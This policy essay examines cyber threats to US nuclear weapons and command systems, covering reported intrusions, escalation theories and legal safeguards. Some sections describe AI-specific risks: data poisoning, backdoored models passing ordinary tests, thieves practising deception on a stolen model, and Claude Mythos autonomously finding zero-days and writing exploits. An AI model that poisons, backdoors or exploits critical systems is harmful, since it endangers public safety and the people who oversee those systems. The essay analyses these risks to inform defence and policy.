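The hackers reportedly reached only ordinary IT systems, not the equipment that runs production. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* explains why that boundary matters. Computers control the machines that shape weapon components to very tight tolerances, and someone who altered the programs or data could make parts slightly wrong, though inspectors would probably catch the errors. A flaw could also enter a weapon's electronics, which have to trigger events in a precisely timed sequence, at any stage from the first chip to final assembly. Subtly altered programs or databases could also mislead the scientists who assess the stockpile. No published account suggests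 that any of this happened in Kansas City.

Hackers can also learn a lot from the office network alone. In July 2026 the United States and more than a dozen allies warned of a Russian campaign against email systems. If a victim on a vulnerable system did no more than open a message, the hackers could take three months of email and the organisation's entire address directory. Lyngaas (2026) reports in *New warnings that Russian operatives are targeting the emails of US nuclear scientists* that the targets included American nuclear scientists. Researchers at the security company Proofpoint thought the hackers wanted news of fusion research, which isn't the same as weapons secrets. But a directory and a few months of email show who works with whom, which would help someone impersonate a colleague later.

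Outsiders can't check how far any of these intruders got, because the evidence is in the department's own records. The department may not know either. Even if it truthfully reports finding nothing on its classified networks, it could have missed a skilled intruder.

### What the auditors found

In October 2018 GAO reported that the Pentagon routinely found cyber vulnerabilities in weapons under development that could stop them from carrying out their missions. Testers using fairly simple tools had taken control of systems and worked largely unnoticed. GAO thought the known flaws were only a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested every weapon, the tests did not cover everything a sophisticated adversary might do, and some companies had refused to let testers examine their software. GAO did not publicly name the weapons, so readers can't tell how many carry nuclear warheads.

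GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the NNSA and its contractors had not fully adopted six basic practices for managing cyber risk in their ordinary IT, such as assigning responsibilities. The agency also had not fully adopted them in its operational technology, which includes the equipment that controls machinery, or in the IT connected with the weapons.

The hackers reportedly did not reach the production equipment at Kansas City. That is less reassuring because the equipment belongs to one of the areas where GAO had found these gaps three years earlier, although the gaps don't show that anyone had broken in.

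A GAO report of 15 October 2026 found that the NNSA's federal workforce fell from 1,991 to 1,755 in little more than a year, while its workload reached the highest level since the Cold War, according to Defense Daily. A smaller staff with more work will probably find it harder to supervise contractors' networks, though the finding isn't about cybersecurity.

### The missiles that went silent

In 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed missiles for an hour because of an improperly installed circuit card. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* cites the failure as an example of what an intruder might cause deliberately.

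The failure could also have looked like the work of an intruder. During that hour, a launch crew could be certain only that the missiles had stopped responding, and a successful cyberattack would have looked the same. Acton argues that in a crisis people may assume the worst about such a failure. The operators may even prefer to blame a hacker if they would otherwise be held responsible for the fault.

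A suspected intrusion can remain unresolved indefinitely, whereas a false missile warning is disproved within about half an hour, when no missiles arrive. A skilled attacker would leave few traces, so a search that finds nothing does not rule out an intrusion. Acton concludes that a government could believe it was under cyberattack simply because it thought its opponent was good at cyberattacks.

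Officials have blamed the wrong party before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. Richard Clarke, then a White House official, later said that the government had "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

A more recent failure, in November 2026, was easier to explain. The NSA's internal classified network went down during what the agency called routine maintenance. A halt to American air traffic and failures at a large bank and an airline had come within the same week. Associated Press' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* reports that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said there was "zero evidence" of hackers in any of these cases. Officials had time to investigate, and no opponent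 was threatening war. If 50 missiles had stopped communicating during a confrontation with Russia, the same assurance would have been harder to give and to believe.

### Gartzke and Lindsay on weapons that must stay hidden

In a 2017 article, the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argued that cyber weapons undermine nuclear deterrence even if everybody thinks clearly. A state has to show that it has nuclear weapons if it wants them to deter others. But if it has secretly found a way to block its opponent's launch orders, it can't reveal this, because the opponent would then repair the network. Lindsay calls this the "cyber commitment problem".

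The victim therefore goes into a crisis believing that all its missiles will work, while the attacker believes that many of them won't. Both stand firm, each expecting the other to give way.

Political scientists often describe this kind of failure with a simple model of bargaining, in which two states dispute a prize and either can go to war over it. They can settle only if:

attacker's estimate − victim's estimate ≤ attacker's cost + victim's cost

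Each side's estimate is the chance it gives the attacker of winning a war. Each side's cost is what it expects to lose by fighting, as a share of the prize.

Suppose both sides put the attacker's chance of winning at 50 per cent and each expects war to cost it 20 per cent of the prize. The attacker will accept anything above 30 per cent of the prize and the victim will concede up to 70, so many deals are possible. Now the attacker secretly gains access to the victim's command network and raises its estimate to 95 per cent. It will no longer accept less than 75 per cent of the prize. The victim doesn't know about the access and still won't concede more than 70, so no deal is acceptable to both.

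These invented losses are far too low for a nuclear war, in which the victim would probably lose much more than whatever was in dispute. With realistic losses, the formula always allows a settlement. The victim may still not offer one, because it trusts its missiles to deter the attacker. The argument therefore still holds, but only if the attacker is confident enough in a piece of hidden software to risk a nuclear war on it.

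There are good reasons to doubt that confidence. An attacker can't try the software on the real network without risking discovery. Acton thinks a perfect "kill switch" for nuclear command is fanciful, since states have several communication systems and could improvise others. At best it would work as a "pause button", and the pause might be longer for some forces than others. Lindsay adds that networks change once a war begins, as equipment gets damaged and the enemy switches to procedures it has kept in reserve. That could make an attacker hesitate, or hurry to use its access before losing it.

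States have sought this kind of advantage, though. During the Cold War, the American programme Canopy Wing was meant to disrupt Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it through spies, and Lindsay quotes their recollection that it sent "ice-cold shivers" down their spines. The episode also shows that such programmes may not stay secret.

### Acton on spying that looks like an attack

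Acton is more concerned with inadvertent escalation, in which actions worsen a conflict without being meant to. Acton's main example does not require anyone to plan an attack.

Every nuclear-armed state wants to know whether its opponent is preparing to launch, especially in a crisis. Hacking into the opponent's command network could reveal this continuously, whereas a satellite in low orbit can observe a given place only while passing over it. Even a government with purely defensive motives therefore has a reason to break in.

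If the opponent discovers the intrusion, it has to work out what the intruder wanted. Analysing the software takes time, and in a crisis the opponent may have to act before it has finished. Even software that can only copy data is a worry, because the intruder could use the same hole to send in more harmful software. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) likewise argues that a network's operator often can't distinguish spying from the preparation that most cyberattacks need. A state that feared an attack might strike first, with cyber or conventional weapons.

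Proof that the intruder was only spying might not reassure the victim much, because stolen data could show where mobile missiles are and so help an enemy destroy them. The victim would also know for certain that its defences had failed, whereas a country that camouflages its launchers seldom learns before an attack that the camouflage hasn't worked.

Reactions would probably differ between countries. China and Russia worry about losing their ability to retaliate, so they might see American spying as an attempt to disarm them. The United States worries less about that. But if it believed Russia was attacking its early-warning network during a war, it might conclude that Russia wanted to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear strike. American policy in 2018 explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on warning and command systems.

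Acton describes two other ways this could happen. Malware meant for a conventional network could spread into a nuclear one, particularly where the two share equipment. A third country could break in during a confrontation between two others, and the victim could mistakenly blame its opponent.

Some of the harm could come in peacetime. A government that feared a cyberattack on its command network might give more officers the authority to launch. It might also remove the electronic locks on its warheads, in case hackers found a way to jam them. Either step would make an unauthorised launch easier.

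### How well the arguments fit the cases

Stuxnet fits part of both arguments. It worked only while it was secret, as Gartzke and Lindsay would expect. It also started as reconnaissance, so an Iranian engineer who found it early would have been right to fear sabotage. Its spread to other computers is a small example of the accident that Acton describes. But there was no nuclear crisis for it to worsen, and Iran did not go to war over it.

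The NNSA intrusions provide less evidence. The American government treated SolarWinds as spying and responded with sanctions, which is weak evidence against the idea that victims assume the worst. But the known intruders reached office systems in peacetime, while Acton's argument is about command networks in a crisis. The 1998 episode is closer to what Acton describes, because it happened during a confrontation and officials blamed the wrong party, though there is no sign that the mistake led to an attack.

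Wider research is fairly reassuring. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* reviews studies of real operations, war games and surveys, and reports that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises. Cyberattacks may provoke less anger than bombs because they usually do little physical damage. However, none of the real operations in these studies can have been a known attack on nuclear command, the kind of attack one would expect to provoke the strongest reaction.

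*Hacking Nuclear Stability* describes the most relevant experiment, a war game with 580 players. Players who feared that their nuclear command had a cyber weakness did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, which is evidence against the simplest version of "use them or lose them". Players who could hack into the other side's command tended to be overconfident and to attack its nuclear forces more aggressively, which is close to what Gartzke and Lindsay feared. Players with a weakness were more inclined to delegate launch authority or to automate, as Acton's argument about peacetime would suggest. Players don't bear the responsibility that leaders do, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

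Lindsay's main reservation about all of the above is that secretly breaking into nuclear command, and keeping control of what happens there, is extremely difficult. The attacker needs long reconnaissance, experts on the victim's equipment, rehearsals, and some idea of how the victim's staff would cope when systems failed. It must then monitor the operation and send instructions to its software without being noticed. Stuxnet took years, even though it targeted only an enrichment plant. Lindsay therefore expects such operations mainly from other nuclear powers, and considers all the routes from hacking to nuclear war very unlikely.

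This difficulty weakens Gartzke and Lindsay's argument more than Acton's. The crisis they describe requires a successful intrusion, or at least an attacker who is sure that it succeeded. Acton's requires only that someone is caught trying, and intruders are more likely to be caught on a well-defended network. A failure like the one in Wyoming could also lead people to suspect an intruder when there is none.

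The networks may also become easier to enter. Senior officers have described the cyber threat to the present American system as "fairly minimal", because the system consists largely of old, hard-wired links with few outside connections. The Pentagon is replacing them with a modern network that shares data with conventional forces. That should make the system more flexible, but it will lose some of the protection its age provided.

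### When the stolen or altered system is a learned model

In late November 2026, Reuters' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* reported an intrusion close to early-warning systems. Cloud One hosts scores of Air Force applications, including Cloud-Based Command and Control, NORAD's main air-defence software. NORAD's *Canadian Air Defence Sector introduces new cloud based command and control* states that this software includes AI and machine learning. Nothing published shows that the hackers accessed the software.

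The reports rely largely on anonymous sources, who differ on how serious the breach was. One of Reuters' sources said that the hackers had reached the control plane, from which administrators manage the whole platform. In *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system but critical parts not impacted* (2026), an Associated Press source called the breach a minor nuisance that had not affected any mission-critical or classified system. That source dated the intrusion to early 2026, while Reuters' sources said that it was discovered only about a month before the report. If both are right, the hackers may have gone unnoticed for most of the year. In 2023 the platform's managers had claimed a "100% success rate" against attacks.

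If intruders did reach a learned model in a system like this, investigators could compare the model's file with a trusted copy and quickly see whether anyone had changed it since delivery. The comparison would not reveal earlier data poisoning, which would affect both copies.

That weakens the usual assurance about "business networks". An intruder who can't cross from the office network to a classified one can still alter data on the office side, and staff may later carry that data across to train a model. No one has reported such a case at the NNSA, and the agency may keep its training data well separated from its office network. But after a breach, investigators would need to know which computers the hackers had reached and also which files had later gone into a model.

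Stealing a learned model also does more to prepare an attack than stealing an ordinary program, whose owner can repair any flaws the thief might find. A thief with a copy of the model can practise deceiving it, then deceive the real one by changing what its sensors detect. This doesn't require entering the network again, so closing the original security hole doesn't help. The owner has to train a new model, which may share the old one's weaknesses if it learns from similar data. Acton's advice that governments should take care before spying on nuclear command therefore applies even more strongly to stealing models, because the victim would have good reason to treat the theft as preparation for an attack.

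The effect on Gartzke and Lindsay's argument is less clear. A weakness that takes months to train away would remain useful for longer after the victim learned of it, so an attacker might be able to reveal it and make an open threat. But the victim could switch the model off if its staff still had the direct sensor feeds and knew how to use them. Otherwise, the attacker would have leverage. An attacker may also misjudge what it has achieved, since even a model's owners often can't predict how it will behave on unfamiliar data.

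*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* concludes that the most dangerous cyberattacks exploit people's trust in data. It also finds that networks with a few large hubs are efficient but can fail badly when an attacker disables one. A model that combines every sensor's data for every command post would be such a hub. A network with many small centres and several routes between them would be more resilient, but also slower and more expensive.

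Faults would also be harder to tell from attacks. In Wyoming the cause was a single badly installed card, which engineers could find and replace. A learned model can make a strange mistake without any faulty part, and a backdoor detector may then raise a false alarm, as happened in the TrojAI programme. If the developers had kept good records of the training data, investigators could train the model again and compare the results. That could take days or weeks, and in a crisis the operators would meanwhile have to manage without the model.

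## Claude Mythos and the search for flaws by AI

Lindsay expects cyberattacks on nuclear command to come mainly from other nuclear powers, because such attacks take years of skilled work. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, that can do part of that work by itself. It finds previously unknown flaws (zero-days) and writes programs that make use of flaws (exploits). The oldest flaw it had found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

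There is no public report of anyone using such a model against a nuclear weapons system. How much a model would help an attacker depends on how closely nuclear software resembles the software Anthropic searched, and how quickly the owners of nuclear systems can fix the flaws they find.

### What Mythos found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests. The researchers put a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection and told Mythos, in effect, to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file.

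The OpenBSD flaw would let an attacker crash machines remotely, but not control them. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. A 17-year-old flaw in a related system, FreeBSD, was more serious because it let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain servers. Mythos found it and wrote a working exploit without human help.

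Earlier models could find flaws but seldom exploit them. Anthropic's next-best model, Opus 4.6, had found several in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times in the same test, though these were successful attempts, not separate flaws. Because Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws in the next version, the test measured skill at writing exploits rather than at finding zero-days.

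Mythos scanned the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, several thousand times. It found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them. It did find ways for somebody with an ordinary user account to take complete control of the machine.

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company gave it to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so they could repair important software before similar models became common. By October, Anthropic was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for access, and had promised them newer models.

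### Deterrence as a bet

Thomas Fraise, a researcher on nuclear weapons, argued in The Conversation in May 2026 that a state relying on nuclear deterrence is betting that its nuclear systems contain no flaw an enemy could exploit, or that nobody will find such a flaw in time. Mythos makes it harder to count on nobody finding one, since it found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, in a search that cost less than a small car.

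The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described a similar bet in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). It found that most American nuclear systems had not been assessed from end to end against the most capable attackers. It expected deterrence to remain viable "only because" few states had such attackers, those states had much to lose, and the United States was confident it could identify who was behind a very large attack. Congress has since required a yearly assessment of the command system's cyber resilience, so the first finding may be out of date.

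The board sorted attackers by what they can do with flaws. The least capable use known flaws, better-funded groups discover new ones, and a few states can spend billions of dollars and many years creating flaws in well-protected systems. Mythos helps people in the lowest group discover new flaws. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening for a way to take over a program and had a working exploit the next morning. But there is no sign that it would help anyone slip an altered chip into a missile, so the most demanding attacks are probably still limited to a few states.

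Fraise's bet can also survive some failures, because a state can deter an attack even if some of its missiles would fail, and an attacker who disabled one submarine would still have to worry about the others. The bet is riskier if many weapons share a component, because one flaw could then affect them all. It is riskier still for false warnings and forged orders, because an attacker might need only a single flaw in the wrong place, and each extra system gives them another place to look.

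### Can anyone show that a system has no flaws?

James Gosler co-chaired the 2013 study, according to CTOvision's *Consider this Defense Science Board warning in light of the OPM hack*. He has argued that engineers cannot show that a very complex component is free of flaws. One reason is that they can't test every possible state of even a small program, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out. A program that stores just 100 yes-or-no values has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. Checking them all at a billion tests a second would take about 40 trillion years.

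Testers can therefore check only a sample. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. A clean report from Mythos would not prove much either, because a later model might find flaws that Mythos had missed.

For simple devices, engineers can write a precise specification and prove mathematically that the design meets it for every possible input, which testing can't do. *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, a Sandia presentation by Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues, states that such methods can ensure the absence of failure. It adds that the devices in nuclear weapons are often simpler than those elsewhere, although the requirements are stricter. *Oses for High Consequence Applications*, by Evans (2022), also of Sandia, asks whether nuclear weapons might benefit from seL4, a small operating-system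 kernel that comes with proofs of this kind. A proof covers only what the specification describes, so it would not reveal a mistake in the specification or a tampered chip.

Gosler's point is more troubling for the systems around the warhead. The F-35, which is due to carry American nuclear bombs in Europe, needs at least 8 million lines of code, according to *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*. It would be very hard to prove all of that code correct.

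### How much carries over to nuclear systems

Much of the software in Anthropic's tests was public, and the model could read the source code. Nuclear software is mostly secret, often custom-built and sometimes decades old, and much of it runs on isolated networks. Some of these differences protect it more than others.

Keeping source code secret does not fully protect a program, because Mythos can take the finished version of a commercial program, reconstruct plausible source code and search that for flaws. Carlini and colleagues used this method to find ways to crash servers remotely and take control of smartphones. They had copies of these commercial programs, but an attacker would first have to steal the software of a missile-warning centre.

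Specialised software is not safe if attackers can obtain a copy. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* describes malicious code that interfered with simulations of weapons explosions, probably in Iran. It targeted specialised programs that were commonly used for such work, so its makers could presumably study their own copies.

The OpenBSD flaw shows that age alone gives code little protection. Old code may be in a language that few engineers still know, which makes it tedious to study. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that work by making an attack tedious to weaken, because a model gets through tedious work quickly. They expect hard barriers to keep their value. An isolated network is closer to a hard barrier, though not a perfect one. The Defense Science Board notes that an infected flash drive compromised classified American military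 networks in 2008.

*Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* points out that NC3's protection comes from its hard-wired links, not the age of its parts, some of which are new. The network that replaces those links will also run more complex software, and its engineers will not have had decades to find and fix its faults.

A government also loses some protection when it builds a commercial operating system or firewall into a nuclear network, because any attacker can obtain the same product and search it for flaws at leisure, without having to steal the code first. The attacker still needs a way into the network.

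The essay recommends running the old and new command systems side by side for a long time and comparing their outputs. It also suggests a separate backup that would perform only the essential functions and so be simple enough to examine thoroughly.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, had to repair two critical flaws while attackers were trying to exploit them. @IT's Japanese account, *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), reports that a PHP developer noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it at the time, and the team couldn't agree on a repair, partly because the options risked breaking other software.

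On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif reported an attack that let a stranger run commands on a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Investigators used AI tools, including Claude Mythos, though a consultant said in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a human at Calif had decided where to look. According to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), researchers at Wiz, another security company, thought that working out the exploit was near the limit of what people could have done unaided. A hostile team could also have found the cause, since two friendly teams reported it on the same day.

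The repair took another 71 days. The developers planned to publish it on 22 October, so that everyone could update at once, but news of the flaws leaked on 20 October and they brought the release forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of its exploit at work. On the morning of the release, the company Chainguard published repaired software more than six hours early, which let attackers compare it with the old version to work out the flaws. TechRadar's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* reports that Amazon had seen the first attempted attacks about four days before the repair was due.

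Two days after the release, hackers began taking over Palo Alto Networks firewall and management servers, which contain PHP. They took over 25, including three in a network affiliated with the US government, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*. The attackers had tailored their exploit to nine versions of the firewall software and used the Chinese language models DeepSeek and Kimi. Investigators suspect a Chinese state group. Palo Alto Networks was among the companies that had received Mythos in April. This early access did not prevent the attack, but it isn't known whether the company had searched the PHP code in its products.

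The damage was smaller than many had feared. Three weeks after the release, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. One likely reason is a standard defence that randomises where a program keeps its code in memory. Carlini and colleagues list a version of this defence among the hard barriers.

On 19 November, more than half of the roughly 50 million exposed servers still lacked the repair, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of installations were already running versions that the developers no longer supported.

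### The same race in a classified system

Unlike PHP's developers, the owners of a nuclear system should know where every copy of their software is, and they can install a repair without publishing it for attackers to study. But fewer people search secret code for flaws, and an enemy who finds one will keep quiet about it. Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organisations to consider taking PHP systems offline if they couldn't repair them, but a state can't easily do that with its missile warning system.

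Repairs are probably slower too. A hasty change could introduce a new fault, so engineers have to test and certify nuclear software before installing it. No public figure seems to exist for how long this takes in NC3.

A simple model shows why the delay matters more as AI improves. Suppose that a system contains one flaw, that attackers and defenders search for it separately, and that each side is equally likely to find it on any given day. The chance that the attacker finds it before the repair is in place is:

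chance attacker is in time = 1 − (d / (a + d)) × e^(−a × R)

Here a and d are the yearly rates at which the attacker and the defender find such a flaw, and R is the repair time in years. The fraction is the chance that the defender finds the flaw first. The last term is the chance that the attacker then fails to find it before the repair is finished. All the search and repair times below are invented.

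| Average time to find the flaw | Chance attacker is in time, two-week repair | Chance attacker is in time, two-year repair |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker 10 years, defender 5 years | 34% | 45% |
| AI makes both ten times faster: 1 year and 6 months | 36% | 91% |
| Attacker has no copy of the code: 100 years and 6 months | 0.5% | 2.5% |

In the second row, AI helps both sides equally, but the owner with slow repairs is far worse off because the attacker now has time to find the flaw while the owner is still certifying the repair. In the third row, the attacker's lack of the code matters much more than the speed of repair. Stealing the code would move the owner from the third row to the second, but the attacker would still have to reach the system, which may be the hardest part.

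The most awkward case is a commercial component inside a classified system. When the supplier publishes a repair, attackers can study it before the repair has been certified for the classified copy. The system's owners may not know that the component is there, just as many buyers of a firewall would not have known that it contained PHP. With a complete list of the software in each system, they could at least identify which public repairs apply to them.

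### Searching one's own code first

A government can use the same models to search its own nuclear software, with access to the source code, manuals and test equipment. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because defenders can remove flaws before new code enters service. They warn, however, that the transition "may be tumultuous". Their long-run argument is probably stronger for nuclear systems than for PHP, whose code anyone can read.

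Some of this may already be happening. AI for NC3 cybersecurity, which Scharre and Depp mentioned, is one of the few nuclear uses of AI that specialists have described as under way. This work may include searching code for flaws, or it may be limited to watching networks for intruders.

The search would also create risks. Officials could not send secret code to an ordinary commercial service, so they would have to run the model on classified computers. A backdoor in the model might make it overlook a flaw chosen by an attacker. The list of flaws it produced would be extremely valuable to a spy, and would stay useful for longer if repairs were slow.

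The main difficulty may be checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them. When Anthropic published its results, software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws that Mythos had found. PHP's developers also had to deal with more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports. A nuclear programme would need people with the expertise and security clearance to do this work.

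Attackers don't always need new flaws. In December 2026 Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* summarised a New York Times report on breaches of sensitive government networks. The hackers used Artex, an AI tool that typically tries known flaws that owners haven't yet repaired. AI can write repairs as well as exploits, but a government that finds flaws faster without speeding up certification will mainly have a longer list of known, unrepaired flaws.

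## The US fail-safe review, Section 1638 and the UN resolution of 2025

Only the governments that own nuclear systems can search them for flaws and repair them, so everyone else has to influence those governments through reviews, laws and diplomacy. In the defence act for fiscal year 2022, the US Congress ordered a review of the safety and security of American nuclear forces. Section 1638 of the act for fiscal year 2025 set out a policy on AI and nuclear safeguards. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems.

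The fail-safe review, Section 1638 and the UN resolution give outsiders no way to inspect the software. The law and the resolution are also mainly about keeping people in charge, which does not keep intruders out or stop a president from acting on a warning they have forged.

### What a fail-safe review examines

A fail-safe review examines how somebody might use nuclear weapons by accident, by mistake or without authority, and how to prevent it. In the early 1990s, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, to lead such a review of American nuclear command and control. According to *The Fail-Safe Review*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), her committee identified important improvements, which the government later made. The fact sheet does not list them. Sam Nunn, who had strongly supported the review as a senator, later became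 NTI's co-chair, so NTI is not a neutral judge of the review's success.

Congress required the defence secretary to set up a new independent committee, and the Pentagon announced the review in October 2022. The review was to cover the safety, security and reliability of the weapons, NC3 and the systems that detect and assess an attack. "Security" would include protection against hacking, and NTI gave cyber threats as a main reason for the review. The announced scope does not mention AI, but it would include a model inside the warning or command systems. It would probably not include Maven, because intelligence and conventional targeting are not listed.

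The review's mandate and scope are public, but its findings do not appear to be. The committee could not be expected to publish everything, because a full list of ways to cause an unauthorised launch would be extremely useful to an enemy. The Pentagon could still publish the number of recommendations and how many it had carried out. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge how demanding the review was. NTI wanted Congress to oversee the review's progress and results, which is probably the best check available, since some members can see the secret parts.

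### The call for reviews that cover AI

In September 2026, Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new fail-safe review that takes AI into account. Williams argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems largely behave as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. AI may undermine all of these assumptions. The point about testing is the best supported, because experiments have shown that a model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests.

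Williams also points out that the people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models. A review committee would need both kinds of expert, but the model builders may not have security clearances.

The two American reviews were about three decades apart, and NTI now wants them to be periodic. Even a review every five years could miss changes to a model that its owners retrain every few months. It would make more sense to repeat the AI part whenever the owners change the model, its supplier or the job it does.

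A government can hold a fail-safe review without trusting its rivals or showing them anything. That may explain why the idea has attracted support from both sides of the Cold War. Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, joined Nunn and others in calling for internal reviews in all nuclear-armed states.

A government could announce a review and never hold it, and nobody abroad would know. But a real review can make weapons safer even if no rival believes it happened, whereas a pledge meant to reassure rivals works only if they believe it.

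### What Section 1638 requires

One of the two parts of *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* is a "sense of Congress", a formal statement of opinion. In it, the US Congress welcomes AI that could make strategic communications and early-warning networks more secure, improve planning and help scientists model warheads. Congress also asks for particular care to ensure that AI does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

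The second part is a statement of policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three safeguards: the functioning of weapons systems, checks that an order is genuine, and "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

Section 1638 addresses hacking better than press coverage of it suggests. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) mentions only the requirement for human action, but an AI program that accepted a forged launch order would also violate the policy. The main gap is early warning, which appears among the opportunities for AI but not among the safeguards.

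The requirement for human action also covers only the carrying out of the president's decision. It does not require anyone to check the information on which the president based that decision. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to develop the provision, describes it more broadly as preserving human judgement over critical decisions.

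Section 1638 is weak as law because it gives no official a specific duty, requires no test or report, and sets no penalty. Someone who thought the Pentagon had ignored it would have little basis for a lawsuit and could not see the evidence.

Section 1638 is harder to undo than a presidential order because only Congress can repeal a statute. President Trump cancelled President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security with a signature. Members of Congress can also quote Section 1638 to a commander in a closed hearing and ask what the command has done about it.

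The defence act for 2026 contains broader rules on military AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* highlights provisions on how the armed forces develop, deploy and secure AI, including one on commercial AI for logistics. General rules on securing AI could also protect nuclear forces where they share models or suppliers with the rest of the military. To make Section 1638 enforceable, Congress would need a more specific rule, such as a duty to report on each learned model in NC3 or a ban on paying for any model that has not passed a stated test.

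### What Biden and Xi agreed

On 16 November 2024, about a month before Section 1638 became law, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Section 1638 concerns the execution of such a decision, although Nextgov treats it and the Lima statement as the same policy.

The statement does not define human control, provide a way to check it or mention hacking. It was fairly easy to make, since neither government is known to want a machine to choose nuclear war. It is valuable mainly because two rivals made the same promise together, which gives their diplomats a starting point for further talks. China's vaguer wording a year later suggests that they have made little progress so far.

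### The text of the UN resolution

Mexico proposed the resolution after consultations that began in July 2025. The automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) shows that Mexico assured states the text would create no new mechanism and have no budgetary implications. Mexico had already made substantial concessions to win support. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-armed states had rejected it anyway.

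In the final version of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence". This wording covers both rule-based systems such as Perimeter and learned models.

The Assembly then urges "nuclear-weapon States" to publish policies on the systems that contain AI. These policies should affirm that people will control and oversee the systems, and that the systems will not by themselves initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly also asks these states to tell international forums how they put the policies into practice, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

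Governments could get round this second request in two ways. The resolution does not define AI, so a state could argue that its rule-based software doesn't count. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) uses a definition that covers only systems trained on data, which would support this argument. The request also refers to "nuclear-weapon States", which in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons means only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could therefore argue that the request is not addressed to them.

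The 2025 UN resolution mentions hacking only in its preamble, where the General Assembly lists "malfunction, exploitation or intrusion" among the limitations of AI that could lead to an accidental or unauthorised nuclear strike. The resolution contains no request that states protect their AI models.

Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on that paragraph. Its delegate objected that the wording seems to confuse general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). The objection is fair, because an intruder can also break into rule-based software. But an intruder who alters training data uses a general weakness to create one specific to AI, so a government has to defend against both. A more serious problem is that the resolution does not name data poisoning or deceptive inputs, which may not require any intrusion.

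The resolution is not legally binding, although it uses the word "demands". The Assembly would learn whether a state had complied only if that state chose to report, and nobody would check the report.

### Why the nuclear-armed states did not vote for it

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the nine opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

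France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), given also on behalf of Britain and the United States, says the resolution does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. This complaint has some basis, because the resolution recognises possible benefits for nuclear disarmament, such as better verification, but does not mention that AI could also reduce false alarms.

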